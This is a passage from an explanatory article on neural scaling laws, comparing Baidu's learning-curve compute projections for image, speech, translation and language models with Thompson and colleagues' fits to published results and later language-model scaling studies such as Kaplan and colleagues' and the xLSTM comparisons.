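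A large part of the compute gap between words and images existed before any projected growth. Dividing the totals by the compute multipliers, on the same published figures, shows that one epoch took about 160 times as much compute for the starting word model, which had about a billion parameters, as for the starting image classifier, which had about 60 million. Growth to the targets widens the gap by a further factor of only about 2.4. Most of the character model's total, by contrast, comes from growth, which depends on a target that may lie below the entropy of English.

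All the totals are for one epoch, although image classifiers often train for many. Training for a hundred epochs would raise the image total to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the lower estimate for one epoch of the translation model. The projected gap between images and language therefore shrinks if only the image classifier trains for more than one epoch.

The running times are also optimistic because Hestness and colleagues started by assuming an accelerator with unlimited memory, while the real chip had 32 gigabytes. A training step needs at least 30 gigabytes for speech and 34 for images, which is close to the chip's capacity. The translation model needs 185 gigabytes, the word model 272 and the character model 1,703.

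### Training the word model in a week

To estimate the effect of the memory limit, Hestness and colleagues worked out how to train the word model in about seven days per epoch. They first added LSTM projection, which shrinks the output of the wide last layer before it reaches the table that scores every possible next word. They also enlarged the vocabulary to match earlier work. Together, these changes cut the estimated time by a factor of 11.7, from about 85 years to 2,707 days, and reduced the total compute to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

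They then made the estimate more realistic by accounting for the limited size of the accelerator's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The cache is far too small for the large tables of numbers that the network multiplies, so the chip has to load the same numbers from its main memory several times. Including these repeated loads raised the estimated time to 4,671 days and lowered the estimated share of the chip's peak speed in use from 80% to 46%. (The paper's table prints 4,071 days, but 4,671 agrees with the text, the 46% and the later steps.) On hardware they could test, the more realistic method's largest error was 15%, compared with 42% for the simpler one.

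| Stage | Accelerators | Days per epoch | Share of peak speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 2,707 | 80% |
| With cache limits | 1 | 4,671 | 46% |
| Data parallelism | 1,024 | 6.2 | 34% |
| Data parallelism, with layers split over 4 accelerators | 2,048 | 7.2 | 14.5% |

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the examples. The accelerators then combine their results and update all the copies together. With 1,024 accelerators, an epoch would take 6.2 days, although exchanging results lowers their speed to 34% of peak. The plan fails because each accelerator would need about 126 gigabytes of memory.

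Hestness and colleagues therefore reduced the number of model copies to 512 and split each one over four accelerators, with a different layer of the network on each. The table that converts input words into numbers was still too large at 59.5 gigabytes, so they cut it into three pieces and moved two of them to accelerators with spare memory. In the final plan, each accelerator needs 31 or 32 gigabytes, just within the limit, and 2,048 accelerators finish an epoch in 7.2 days.

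Because of the memory limit, the 2,048 accelerators together use about 14,700 accelerator-days on an epoch that one ideal accelerator would finish in 2,707 days. Hestness and colleagues concluded that chips for recurrent networks needed much more memory and larger caches, while chip designers at the time were focusing on faster arithmetic.

Two parts of the plan were untested, the batch size and the change to the network. Each update would use 65,536 sequences, about twice the largest batch in the earlier work the paper cites, and the paper suggests only that such batches might be feasible with future techniques. The projection for the word model uses the learning curve of the original LSTM, and the paper gives none for the altered network. If different designs have parallel learning curves, as the 2017 experiments suggested, the altered network would gain as much from extra data, but it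 might start from a higher or lower error. At an exponent of −0.066, a starting error only 1% higher would require about 16% more data to reach the same target.

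## Why do language models need so much more growth than image or speech models?

Language models need more growth mainly because their learning curves are flatter. Baidu's projected multipliers greatly understate this difference, because its language targets were much closer to their starting points than its image target was.

### Halving the error in each domain

The table compares the domains by what it would take to halve each one's error measure. The figures are calculated from the exponents that Hestness and colleagues published in 2019 and are not themselves published projections. The data multiplier is 2^(1/|β_g|), and the other two multipliers follow from it as before, for one epoch.

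| Domain | β_g | β_p | Data | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, top-1 error | −0.309 | 0.57 | 9.4× | 3.6× | 34× |
| Speech, character error rate | −0.291 | 0.54 | 11× | 3.6× | 39× |
| Translation, wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 0.68 | 225× | 40× | 9,000× |
| Language, characters, cross-entropy | −0.092 | 0.89 | 1,900× | 820× | 1.5 million× |
| Language, words, cross-entropy | −0.066 | 0.68 | 36,000× | 1,300× | 46 million× |

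The figures for text are very sensitive to small differences in slope. With the exponent of −0.070 that the Baidu group measured for its recurrent highway network, the word model would need 17 million times the compute instead of 46 million.

Halving is a sensible goal for images and speech, but it may be impossible for text. Half of the word model's starting cross-entropy is about 1.7 nats per word, at which the model would typically give the true next word a probability of 1 in 5, up from 1 in 29. By the rough conversion used earlier, 1.7 nats per word is 0.44 bits per character, below Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 for the entropy of English. Half of the character model's starting cross-entropy is 0.65 bits, just above that limit and well below Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit. Translation may also have a lower limit, because many sentences have several good translations and the Baidu group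 scored each word piece against a single reference.

Differences between the error measures explain only part of the gap. Hestness and colleagues also measured cross-entropy for their image networks in 2017 and found an exponent of −0.35, so halving it would take about 7 times the data. Cross-entropy therefore falls much faster with more data for images than for text. One reason is that the lowest achievable cross-entropy is much higher for text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next word in the way a photograph usually determines its label. A high minimum makes the fitted curve flatter if the fit doesn't account for it.

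### The factors behind the multipliers

Each compute multiplier depends on the error exponent, the model-size exponent and the distance to the target (the starting error divided by the target error). To separate their effects, the table shows each multiplier recalculated with one exponent replaced by the image classifier's value. The calculations use the printed errors and exponents, so the results for speech and characters differ somewhat from the published projection.

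| Domain | Starting error ÷ target | Compute multiplier | With the image error exponent | With the image model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 1.36 | 2,450 | 5 | 1,470 |
| Language, characters | 1.86 | 330,000 | 44 | 39,000 |
| Translation | 2.33 | 68,000 | 100 | 33,000 |
| Speech | 2.38 | 97 | 75 | 106 |
| Images | 3.88 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The error exponent matters most. If cross-entropy on words fell as steeply as image error does, the word model would reach its target with 2.7 times the data and 5 times the compute. The model-size exponent accounts for a factor of about 2 in word modelling and translation, and about 9 in character modelling.

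The word model needs more growth even though its target requires a smaller proportional improvement than the image classifier's. If it had to cut its cross-entropy by a factor of 3.88, the factor by which the image classifier had to cut its error, it would need about 800 million times the data. It would also have to reach 0.87 nats per word, far below any of the estimates of the entropy of English.

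Total compute also depends on the number of examples and the compute that each one takes. At its target, the word model has about 750 times as many words to process as the image classifier has images, and 33 times as many parameters. But it performs only about 6 FLOP per parameter per word, while the image classifier performs 1,111 per image. One epoch of the word model therefore takes about 130 times as much compute. The published epoch time implies roughly three times more, because of the inconsistency in sequence length described earlier. The word model's lower compute per example thus narrows the gap between the domains.

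Sequence length makes little difference to the total for a recurrent network, since longer sequences also mean fewer of them. For a Transformer, longer sequences do add compute, because attention compares each token with the others in its context. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, allows an estimate. Relative to the basic count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, attention over the context adds a fraction of about

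context length / (12 × network width)

where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With a width of 4,096, attention adds about 17% at a context of 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it would add about 270%.

### Recurrence and language are separate problems

Recurrence doesn't seem to explain why Baidu's word, character and translation models need so much growth. All three are recurrent, but so is the speech recogniser, and its projected network has almost the same number of parameters as the image classifier. An epoch takes almost as long, and each example needs less arithmetic, at 0.56 trillion FLOP per recording compared with 0.88 trillion per image. The speech recogniser's learning curve is also nearly as steep as the image classifier's. Across Baidu's LSTM-based networks, from speech to words, the slope varied more than fourfold by task.

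Learning curves for text are also flat in networks without recurrence. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the tables that represent words and positions. They trained one network design on subsets of a web-text dataset of about 23 billion tokens and ended each run when cross-entropy on unseen text stopped falling. Cross-entropy fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.095, close to the −0.094 that the Baidu group found for its recurrent character models. The agreement is partly a coincidence because the two groups divided text into different units, but the result rules out recurrence as the main cause of the flat slope. At −0.095, halving the cross-entropy would take about 1,500 times the data.

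### What recurrence changes

Recurrence mainly affects how efficiently a chip can do the arithmetic. The table compares the projected networks on the accelerator that Hestness and colleagues assumed.

| Domain | Bytes moved per parameter in each step, at any batch size | Batch size | FLOP per byte moved | Memory needed (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 1,755 | 128 | 35 | 272 |
| Language, characters | 3,510 | 96 | 26 | 1,703 |
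| Translation | 533 | 96 | 27 | 185 |
| Speech | 3,100 | 128 | 26 | 30 |
| Images | 67 | 32 | about 70 | 34 |

A recurrent network uses the same parameters at every time step, and the count behind these figures includes loading them from memory each time. Dividing the first column by the sequence length confirms this for the text models. The result is 21 to 23 bytes per parameter per step for the word model (1,755 bytes over 80 words), the character model (3,510 over 150 characters) and the translation model (533 over about 25 word pieces). A convolutional network also reuses its parameters, but it applies each filter to all positions of the picture in one operation, so the count includes far fewer loads.

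This memory traffic lowers the ratio of arithmetic to bytes moved, which engineers call operational intensity. With 32 sequences per step, the word model would do only about 9 FLOP per byte. The assumed accelerator needs 19.9 to run at full speed, so it would spend more than half its time waiting for memory. Recurrent networks therefore need larger batches than the image classifier, which reaches about 70 FLOP per byte at a batch size of 32.

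A batch large enough to bring the word model close to its highest operational intensity often takes 5 to 20 times the memory of a small one. A batch that just reaches the chip's threshold takes less memory, but the network runs about 40% slower because many individual operations still wait for data. Hestness and colleagues chose batches about 1.5 times larger than the threshold size for the recurrent networks.

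The batch size per accelerator also limits how many accelerators can share the work. Developers can split a batch of 65,536 images over 2,048 accelerators at 32 images each, but a batch of 65,536 sequences at 128 each fills only 512. Using more accelerators requires either enlarging the total batch, which may harm training, or splitting the network itself, as in the plan for training the word model in a week.

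Recurrence also limits parallel computation within a sequence because each time step needs the state from the previous step, whereas a Transformer can process all the positions of a training sequence at once.

The language models' very large memory requirements, however, come from their size. The 2019 paper lists such requirements among the features of recurrent networks, but the recurrent speech network needs only 30 gigabytes, slightly less than the image classifier. The word model needs about 12 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with about 43 for the image classifier, which has to hold large intermediate results. The word model's total is much higher because it has 33 times as many parameters.

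### Why the slopes differ

Hestness and colleagues suspected in 2017 that the structure of each problem sets its exponent, and they published precise descriptions of the inputs, outputs and error measures to encourage others to work out how. Theorists have since developed two main explanations, one based on the number of ways data can vary and one on how often rare patterns occur.

A photograph in the Baidu experiments consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), but most combinations of those numbers look like noise. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the subject, its position and the lighting. The number of independent ways data can vary is called its intrinsic dimension, d, and the set of realistic examples is called the data manifold.

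Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, treat a neural network as a program that fits a smooth function over this manifold. Suppose N parameters let the network divide the manifold into about N cells. The width of each cell then shrinks as N^(−1/d). A network that draws straight pieces through a smooth curve makes an error proportional to the square of the width, and squaring that error for the loss gives the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as

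loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the loss then takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many at d = 8 and about 1,000 times as many at d = 40. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their Transformers scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.076, which would correspond to a dimension of about 53.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended this argument to the amount of data. They also found that merging image classes into broader categories did not change the exponents, while using different images or adding noise to them had a strong effect. This suggests that the inputs affect the exponents more than the labels do.

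The theory explains why slopes could differ between domains, but the Baidu results don't test it well. The raw dimension of the inputs predicts the wrong order of slopes, because the Baidu group described text as low-dimensional and images as high-dimensional, yet images have the steeper curves. The theory therefore needs text to have a larger intrinsic dimension than photographs. Researchers have to measure that dimension separately, because calculating it from the slope, as with the figure of 53, makes the explanation circular. Sharma and Kaplan avoided this problem by using artificial data whose dimension they could choose.

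Some learning problems contain a fixed number of things to learn. For example, Hestness and colleagues proved that a program that estimates a coin's bias by counting heads has an error exponent of −0.5. Text contains an enormous number of names, facts, idioms and constructions, most of them rare. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed that a simple learner that memorises each pattern when it first appears can produce power-law curves of different slopes.

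Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^−(1+a), so a smaller a means rare patterns make up a larger share of the data. After m examples, the learner has usually seen the patterns with frequency above 1/m, which are roughly the m^(1/(1+a)) most common ones. The remaining error is the share of the data made up of the other patterns. This share is proportional to m^(−a/(1+a)), so the error exponent is −a/(1+a).

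With a = 0.07, the exponent is about −0.066, as in word modelling. Ten times the data then lets the learner pick up nearly 9 times as many patterns, but the new ones are so rare that the error falls by only 14%. With a = 0.45, the exponent is about −0.31, as in image classification. With ten times the data, the learner picks up only 5 times as many patterns, but the error halves.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that networks acquire knowledge and skills in separate chunks, starting with the ones they use most often. They grouped a language model's predictions to find candidate chunks, and tentatively reported that the frequencies of these chunks roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

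The idea can also be tested against the model-size exponents. If each pattern takes up a fixed number of parameters, the network has to grow with the number of patterns, which gives β_p = 1/(1+a), or 1 − |β_g|. This predicts 0.93 for words (the published value is 0.68), 0.91 for characters (0.89), 0.87 for translation (0.68), 0.71 for speech (0.54) and 0.69 for images (0.57). The theory correctly predicts that parameters grow faster for language than for speech and images, but only the character model grows about as fast as predicted. The other networks grow more slowly, possibly because networks share parameters between related patterns.

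Under the same assumption, loss should also fall more slowly with data than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with exponents of −0.095 for data and −0.076 for parameters. Their fits don't include a floor on the loss, so this mismatch isn't decisive.

Both theories have to explain why the slope depends on whether a model predicts words or characters. On the same dataset, Baidu's recurrent highway networks had an exponent of −0.070 for words and about −0.094 for characters. The intrinsic dimension or the distribution of patterns must therefore depend on the units, unless the different floors account for the gap.

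If the data determines the slope, changing the data should change the slope. Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that discarding the least useful examples in the right way can make error fall exponentially instead of as a power law, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

### Does the network design change the slope?

The Baidu experiments suggested that a better design lowers the learning curve without changing its slope, but the team compared only recurrent designs. For language, the most important comparison is between the LSTM and the Transformer, which replaced it.

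Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same dataset with the same context of 1,024 tokens. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. This fits the LSTM's design, which must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Because the comparison matched models by parameter count, it doesn't show how they differ at equal compute.

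Gundlach and colleagues compared single-layer LSTMs and Transformers at equal compute. They trained models of various widths on web text, tuned the learning rate for each design, and subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats per token. They then fitted a power law in compute to the best results for each design. The exponent was −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's curve was steeper.

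Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies this ratio by about 18. Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels. If that estimate is right, projections based on LSTM curves overstate the compute that later language models needed, and by more for harder targets.

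Later improvements to the Transformer had much less effect. When the group replaced four modern components with older versions, the exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089. Training with SGD instead of Adam barely changed the slope, which agrees with the Baidu result for character models.

One reason to treat the LSTM result cautiously is that the networks were small, with at most 29 million parameters, while the Baidu projection for words assumes 23.8 billion. Another is that some of the difference in slope may come from how the two designs divided their parameters at small sizes. The largest LSTM had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, so the table that represents the vocabulary took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest Transformer had less than half its parameters in the table.

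Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, since few researchers have studied it. They also used sequences of only 128 tokens. Longer sequences would probably have favoured the Transformer, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs performed worst on later tokens.

Studies of other domains disagree too. Gundlach and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who reported little change in exponents between architectures for translation, and Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs on speech audio.

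Newer recurrent networks have narrowed or reversed the gap. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with a version of the xLSTM, an extended LSTM, that can process the positions of a training sequence in parallel. Their 672 training runs covered networks of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, far beyond the range in the LSTM study.

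The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at the same compute across the whole range, and its slope stayed the same whether the team trained it on 22 or 2,200 tokens per parameter. Some of the researchers had helped develop the xLSTM, and the study measured only cross-entropy on one training dataset, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

The most efficient Transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM does better because its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger network. The saving grows with context length, because attention's compute grows with the square of the context length and the xLSTM's grows only in proportion to it. When the team increased the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens at the same compute budget, the most efficient Transformer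 became markedly smaller, while the most efficient xLSTM shrank only slightly.

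## What do projections drawn from published results say instead?

For images, Thompson and colleagues' fit to published results gives a far more pessimistic projection than the Baidu curves. They searched 1,058 papers for the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020) and 1,527 for a heavily revised version (July 2022). The projections in the two versions differ by a factor of 100 or more.

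### Fitting a line through the field

Thompson and colleagues fitted a line of the form:

log(error) = a + b · log(compute)

They define performance as 1/error, so a slope of b means that compute grows as performance to the power 1/|b|. With a slope of −0.1, compute grows as the 10th power, and halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the compute. The corresponding power from the Baidu exponents is (1 + β_p)/|β_g|, so the two can be compared directly.

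The 2022 version measures compute as network operations and as hardware burden. Network operations are the FLOP in one pass through the network, multiplied by the passes per epoch and the number of epochs, and summed over every stage of training. The 2020 version counted only a single pass. Hardware burden is less precise, because chips rarely run at full speed, but papers outside image classification more often report the figures needed to calculate it. Thompson and colleagues also count the compute that some teams spend on automated searches for a good network design, which the Baidu projection excludes.

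The table gives the 2022 results. The last column is 2 raised to the fitted power.

| Task and compute measure | Models | Power of performance | 95% interval | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, network operations | 80 | 12.1 | 10.6–14.1 | 4,400× |
| Same, 10% most efficient models | 80 | 11.9 | 10.6–13.5 | 3,800× |
| Same, with a time trend | 80 | 15.5 | 13.3–18.5 | 46,000× |
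| ImageNet, hardware burden | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5–12.3 | 1,800× |
| Object detection (MS COCO), hardware burden | 20 | 16.0 | 13.0–21.3 | 66,000× |
| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1), hardware burden | 12 | 10.5 | 8.3–14.3 | 1,400× |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003), hardware burden | 12 | 37.2 | 20.4–200 | 160 billion× |

The paper's best-known claim is that halving the ImageNet error takes more than 5,000 times the compute. That number comes from rounding the slope to −0.08, which gives a power of 12.5. The unrounded slope of −0.082 gives about 4,400. The confidence interval is much wider than this difference, running from about 1,500 to 17,500.

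Compute explains 71% of the variation in the logarithm of ImageNet error. Systems that waste compute could distort the fitted line, so the second row of the table gives the slope along the edge of the data, where systems get the lowest error for their compute. That slope is almost the same.

The two ImageNet measures, network operations and hardware burden, are not independent. Only 36 of the 104 ImageNet models had enough information to calculate hardware burden. Thompson and colleagues estimated it for the rest from those models' network operations, using a conversion formula based on the 11 models that had both measures.

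### Three years of better algorithms

The time trend in the third row separates the effect of extra compute from the effect of better methods. In that fit, ten times the compute lowers the logarithm of the error by 0.065, and each year lowers it by 0.022, or 0.066 over three years. Thompson and colleagues therefore conclude that three years of better algorithms reduce error about as much as 10 times the compute. The same calculation with the 2020 coefficients gives about 12 times.

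Other estimates for image classification are of the same order. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or rose about 5-fold in three years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimates that better algorithms halve compute requirements every nine months, a 16-fold reduction in three years. Its confidence interval of 4 to 25 months implies a three-year reduction of about 3-fold to about 500-fold.

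Still, including the time trend makes the outlook for scaling worse. Attributing part of the past improvement to better methods leaves less attributable to compute, so the power rises from 12.1 to 15.5. On these coefficients, reducing error from 9% to 5% with fixed compute would take almost 12 years of better algorithms.

The fit also assumes that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which contradicts this assumption for language models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies the Transformer as a compute-dependent advance. If image classification has had advances of this kind, some of the gain that the regression attributes to compute came from compute and better design together.

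### The fourth-power floor

Thompson and colleagues argue that some of this appetite for compute is unavoidable. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Statistical theory says that prediction error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling performance therefore takes at least four times the data.
2. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to n.
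3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as n². Since n grows as performance squared, compute grows at least as performance to the fourth power.

Halving the error would then take at least 16 times the compute. The Baidu formula also gives a factor of 16 if the error exponent is −0.5 and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, because compute then scales as (1/error)^4, where the exponent is (1 + 1)/0.5 = 4.

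A small simulation in the paper illustrates why more flexible models need more data and compute. The simulated data depended on 10 factors out of 1,000 candidates. A model given only the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with regularisation. Regularisation reduced compute much less than data, because the program still had to process all the candidates.

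The fourth power isn't a strict lower bound for real networks. The second step fails if the best network grows more slowly than the data, and Hestness and colleagues found this in every domain they measured. Their image exponents give a power of 5.1 for top-1 error and 3.2 for top-5 error. The first step also assumes a loss that changes smoothly with the network's output, such as cross-entropy, but top-1 error jumps whenever the most likely label changes. The argument does show that statistics alone doesn't require a power of 12. Thompson and colleagues take the gap between 4 and 12 as a sign that substantial improvements might be possible.

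Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, reached a similar view by studying an idealised problem with no noise, where a network could in principle learn the answer exactly. He found that the errors remained very far from the lower limit.

### What 5% and 1% error would take

Thompson and colleagues projected compute by extending two types of curve, which they call polynomial and exponential, to lower error rates. The polynomial curve is the power law above. In the exponential curve, compute grows exponentially with performance, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error. The table gives the ImageNet projections in total FLOP. The 2020 version printed them in billions of FLOP.

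| ImageNet top-1 error | 2020, polynomial | 2020, exponential | 2022, polynomial | 2022, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the time (11.5% in 2020, 9% in 2022) | 10²³ | 10²³ | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | 10¹²⁹ | 10³³ | 10⁹² |

At 2022 cloud prices, reaching 5% error would cost about $1 billion under the polynomial projection and about $100 trillion under the exponential one. Thompson and colleagues offered the projections to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They noted that past growth in compute had come largely from running more machines for longer, which raises costs almost as fast as compute. AlexNet trained on 2 GPUs for five or six days, while a record-setting image classifier from 2020 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 11 days.

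The projected compute depends heavily on the choice of curve. Cutting error from 9% to 5% takes 567 times the compute on the polynomial curve and about a million times on the exponential one. Thompson and colleagues also tested a straight line between error and the logarithm of compute, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes 3.3 percentage points of error. Extending that line would give 5% error for only about 16 times the compute and zero error soon afterwards, which is impossible. All these curves fit the existing data reasonably well. Thompson and colleagues preferred the polynomial because it explained more of the variation, although that measure isn't strictly comparable between a fit to error and a fit to its logarithm.

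### How the 5% figure moved in two years

The 2020 version projected that going from the best existing error to 5% would take about 10⁵ times more compute. The 2022 version projected 567 times more. The 567 figure follows from the hardware-burden fit, since (9/5)^10.8 is about 570. The confidence interval for that fit gives a range of about 270 to 1,400.

Part of the drop reflects real progress, because the starting error had fallen from 11.5% to 9%. The rest comes from a steeper line. The 2020 slope for hardware burden was −0.07, equivalent to a power of about 14, and was fitted to 13 models with a standard error of 0.02. Varying the slope by two standard errors either way puts the increase needed to reach 5% error anywhere between about 2,000 times and a trillion times. With the 2022 slope, the projected increase is about 8,000 times from a starting error of 11.5% and 567 times from 9%.

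The projections for other tasks moved even more:

| Task and target error | 2020, polynomial | 2022, polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 30% | 10³² | 10²³ |
| Object detection, 10% | 10⁵³ | 10³¹ |
| Question answering, 2% | 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ |
| Finding names in text, 2% | 10⁵² | 10³⁹ |

The estimate for question answering went up because the 2022 version scored answers by exact match with a reference answer, a stricter measure than the one in the 2020 version. People match the reference answers exactly only 82.3% of the time, so reaching 2% error would probably require a system to reproduce the quirks of the people who wrote the references. The estimates for object detection fell by 9 and 22 orders of magnitude in two years, which is a good reason to treat the fits outside ImageNet only as illustrations.

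### The missing domains

ImageNet is by far the best-documented benchmark in the collection. Gabriel Manso, one of the paper's authors, again used it as his example in a talk summarised by the Computing Community Consortium (2024). For most other tasks, few papers report enough about their training runs to estimate the compute used. The 1,527 papers yielded 785 models, of which 114 had data on hardware burden and 91 had data on network operations.

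Neither version includes a projection for speech recognition. In 2022, Thompson and colleagues found 90 papers on a standard set of telephone conversations, but only 7 models with usable compute data.

Only the 2020 version includes a projection for translation, which is 10³² FLOP to reach a 30% "error" on English to French. This error is 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Even a human translator may not get a perfect score, and the lowest possible error is unknown. The 2022 version drops the projection because the compute of the available systems varied too little to estimate a reliable slope.

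Thompson and colleagues excluded generative language models because they used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. They included question answering and finding names in text, but neither task corresponds to Baidu's word and character models, so the two projections can be compared only on image classification.

### Why the image projection is so much more pessimistic

Halving the top-1 error takes about 34 times the compute according to the Baidu exponents, and about 4,400 times according to the 2022 network-operations fit. Cutting it from 19.4% to 5%, the full step in the Baidu projection, takes 1,000 times the compute by the first estimate and about 13 million times by the second. The published results include years of design improvements, so they should have shown a smaller increase in compute than a curve for a single design. Thompson and colleagues expected this too, but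 acknowledge that they found otherwise.

The most likely reason is the amount of data. In the Baidu experiments, the number of images grew along with the network. ImageNet's training set has stayed at about 1.3 million images, so teams that used only that set had to use extra compute for larger networks, more detailed images or more epochs, each of which has diminishing returns while the data stays the same. Some later systems first trained on other, larger image collections. The compute totals include that stage, but the regression has no variable for the amount of data.

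Errors in the compute figures make the projection more pessimistic. Ordinary regression assumes that all the scatter is in the error rates, but papers report training times loosely and often don't make clear whether they count a multiplication and an addition as one operation or two. These errors flatten the fitted line, which raises the estimated power. Running the regression the other way, with all the scatter in compute, gives a power of 0.712/0.082 ≈ 8.7 (the share of variation explained divided by the slope). Halving the error would then take about 400 times the compute. If both quantities are noisy, the true figure probably lies between 400 and 4,400, still well above Baidu's 34.

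An error floor would have a similar effect. The published systems reach much lower error rates than Baidu's networks did, and as those rates approach the share of images with wrong or ambiguous labels, each further reduction takes more compute.

### Scaling up and scaling down

The 2020 version did not discuss experiments that train one design at many sizes. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, objected to this in July 2020 in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*. He found it remarkable that a paper on how performance scales with compute had ignored these controlled experiments and relied on scattered results from the literature. The 2020 reference list includes neither the Baidu study nor OpenAI's scaling laws for language models. The 2022 version cites both and argues that controlled experiments can make scaling look better than it is.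 Gwern was not persuaded by the new material, but granted that it at least acknowledged the earlier research.

The slope of error against compute can be measured in two ways. Scaling up means adding compute and measuring how the best achievable error falls. Scaling down means shrinking a good large model and measuring how its error rises. The two lines can have the same slope but mean different things. Thompson and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that becomes useless if its training uses one FLOP less. Its error falls steeply with that last FLOP, but this shows only that the smaller version is bad, not how a larger version would perform.

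The main evidence comes from three families of image networks. The comparison uses the compute of a single pass because the papers don't report enough to calculate the total.

- **ResNet** has a much steeper slope than the field, but its members have higher error than the best networks with the same compute.
- **NASNet**, a family that came out of an automated design search, has an error that falls as if compute grew only as the 5.3rd power of performance. Extending its line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, gives an error of 6.85%, more than 2 points better than the best published result. Nobody had reported a NASNet that good.
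- **EfficientNet** stays close to the best results at most sizes. Its power is 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 for the field.

The warning holds for a model family whose designers optimised the large version and then shrank it. It applies much less to the Baidu curves, because Hestness and colleagues started with the smallest dataset and searched for the best network again at each dataset size. Still, they chose designs already known to do well on large datasets and removed most regularisation, which may have made the smallest networks less accurate and the curve steeper.

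The NASNet example is also weaker than it looks. There may be no giant NASNet because the family stops improving, or because researchers moved on to other designs. A giant NASNet trained on the same 1.3 million images might well have fallen short for lack of data. That would be a failure of extrapolation with a fixed dataset, whereas the Baidu projection calls for 81 times more images.

The strongest reply is that a steep slope is sometimes a real advantage, as the Transformer's was over the LSTM. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. Someone who saw only the small models and took the Transformer's steep slope to mean that it deteriorates when shrunk would have rejected the design that later proved better. The only way to find out whether a slope holds at larger scales is to train a larger model.

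This also limits what we can conclude from the Baidu image curve. The projection extends the curve far beyond the original dataset, with no larger training run to check it. It also uses only ResNets, which Thompson and colleagues found lag behind the best designs.

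## How have later scaling laws changed the projections in each domain?

Later studies added a floor to the power law and, for language, changed how fast the network has to grow with the data. The new growth rule lowers Baidu's compute projection for the word model about tenfold. Adding the floor can change the projection by a factor of thousands.

### Language: how to split the compute

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to cross-entropy:

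loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute of a run that splits it optimally between parameters and data. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and most of the largest language models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

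Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 Transformers on 5 to 500 billion tokens and estimated the best division in three ways:

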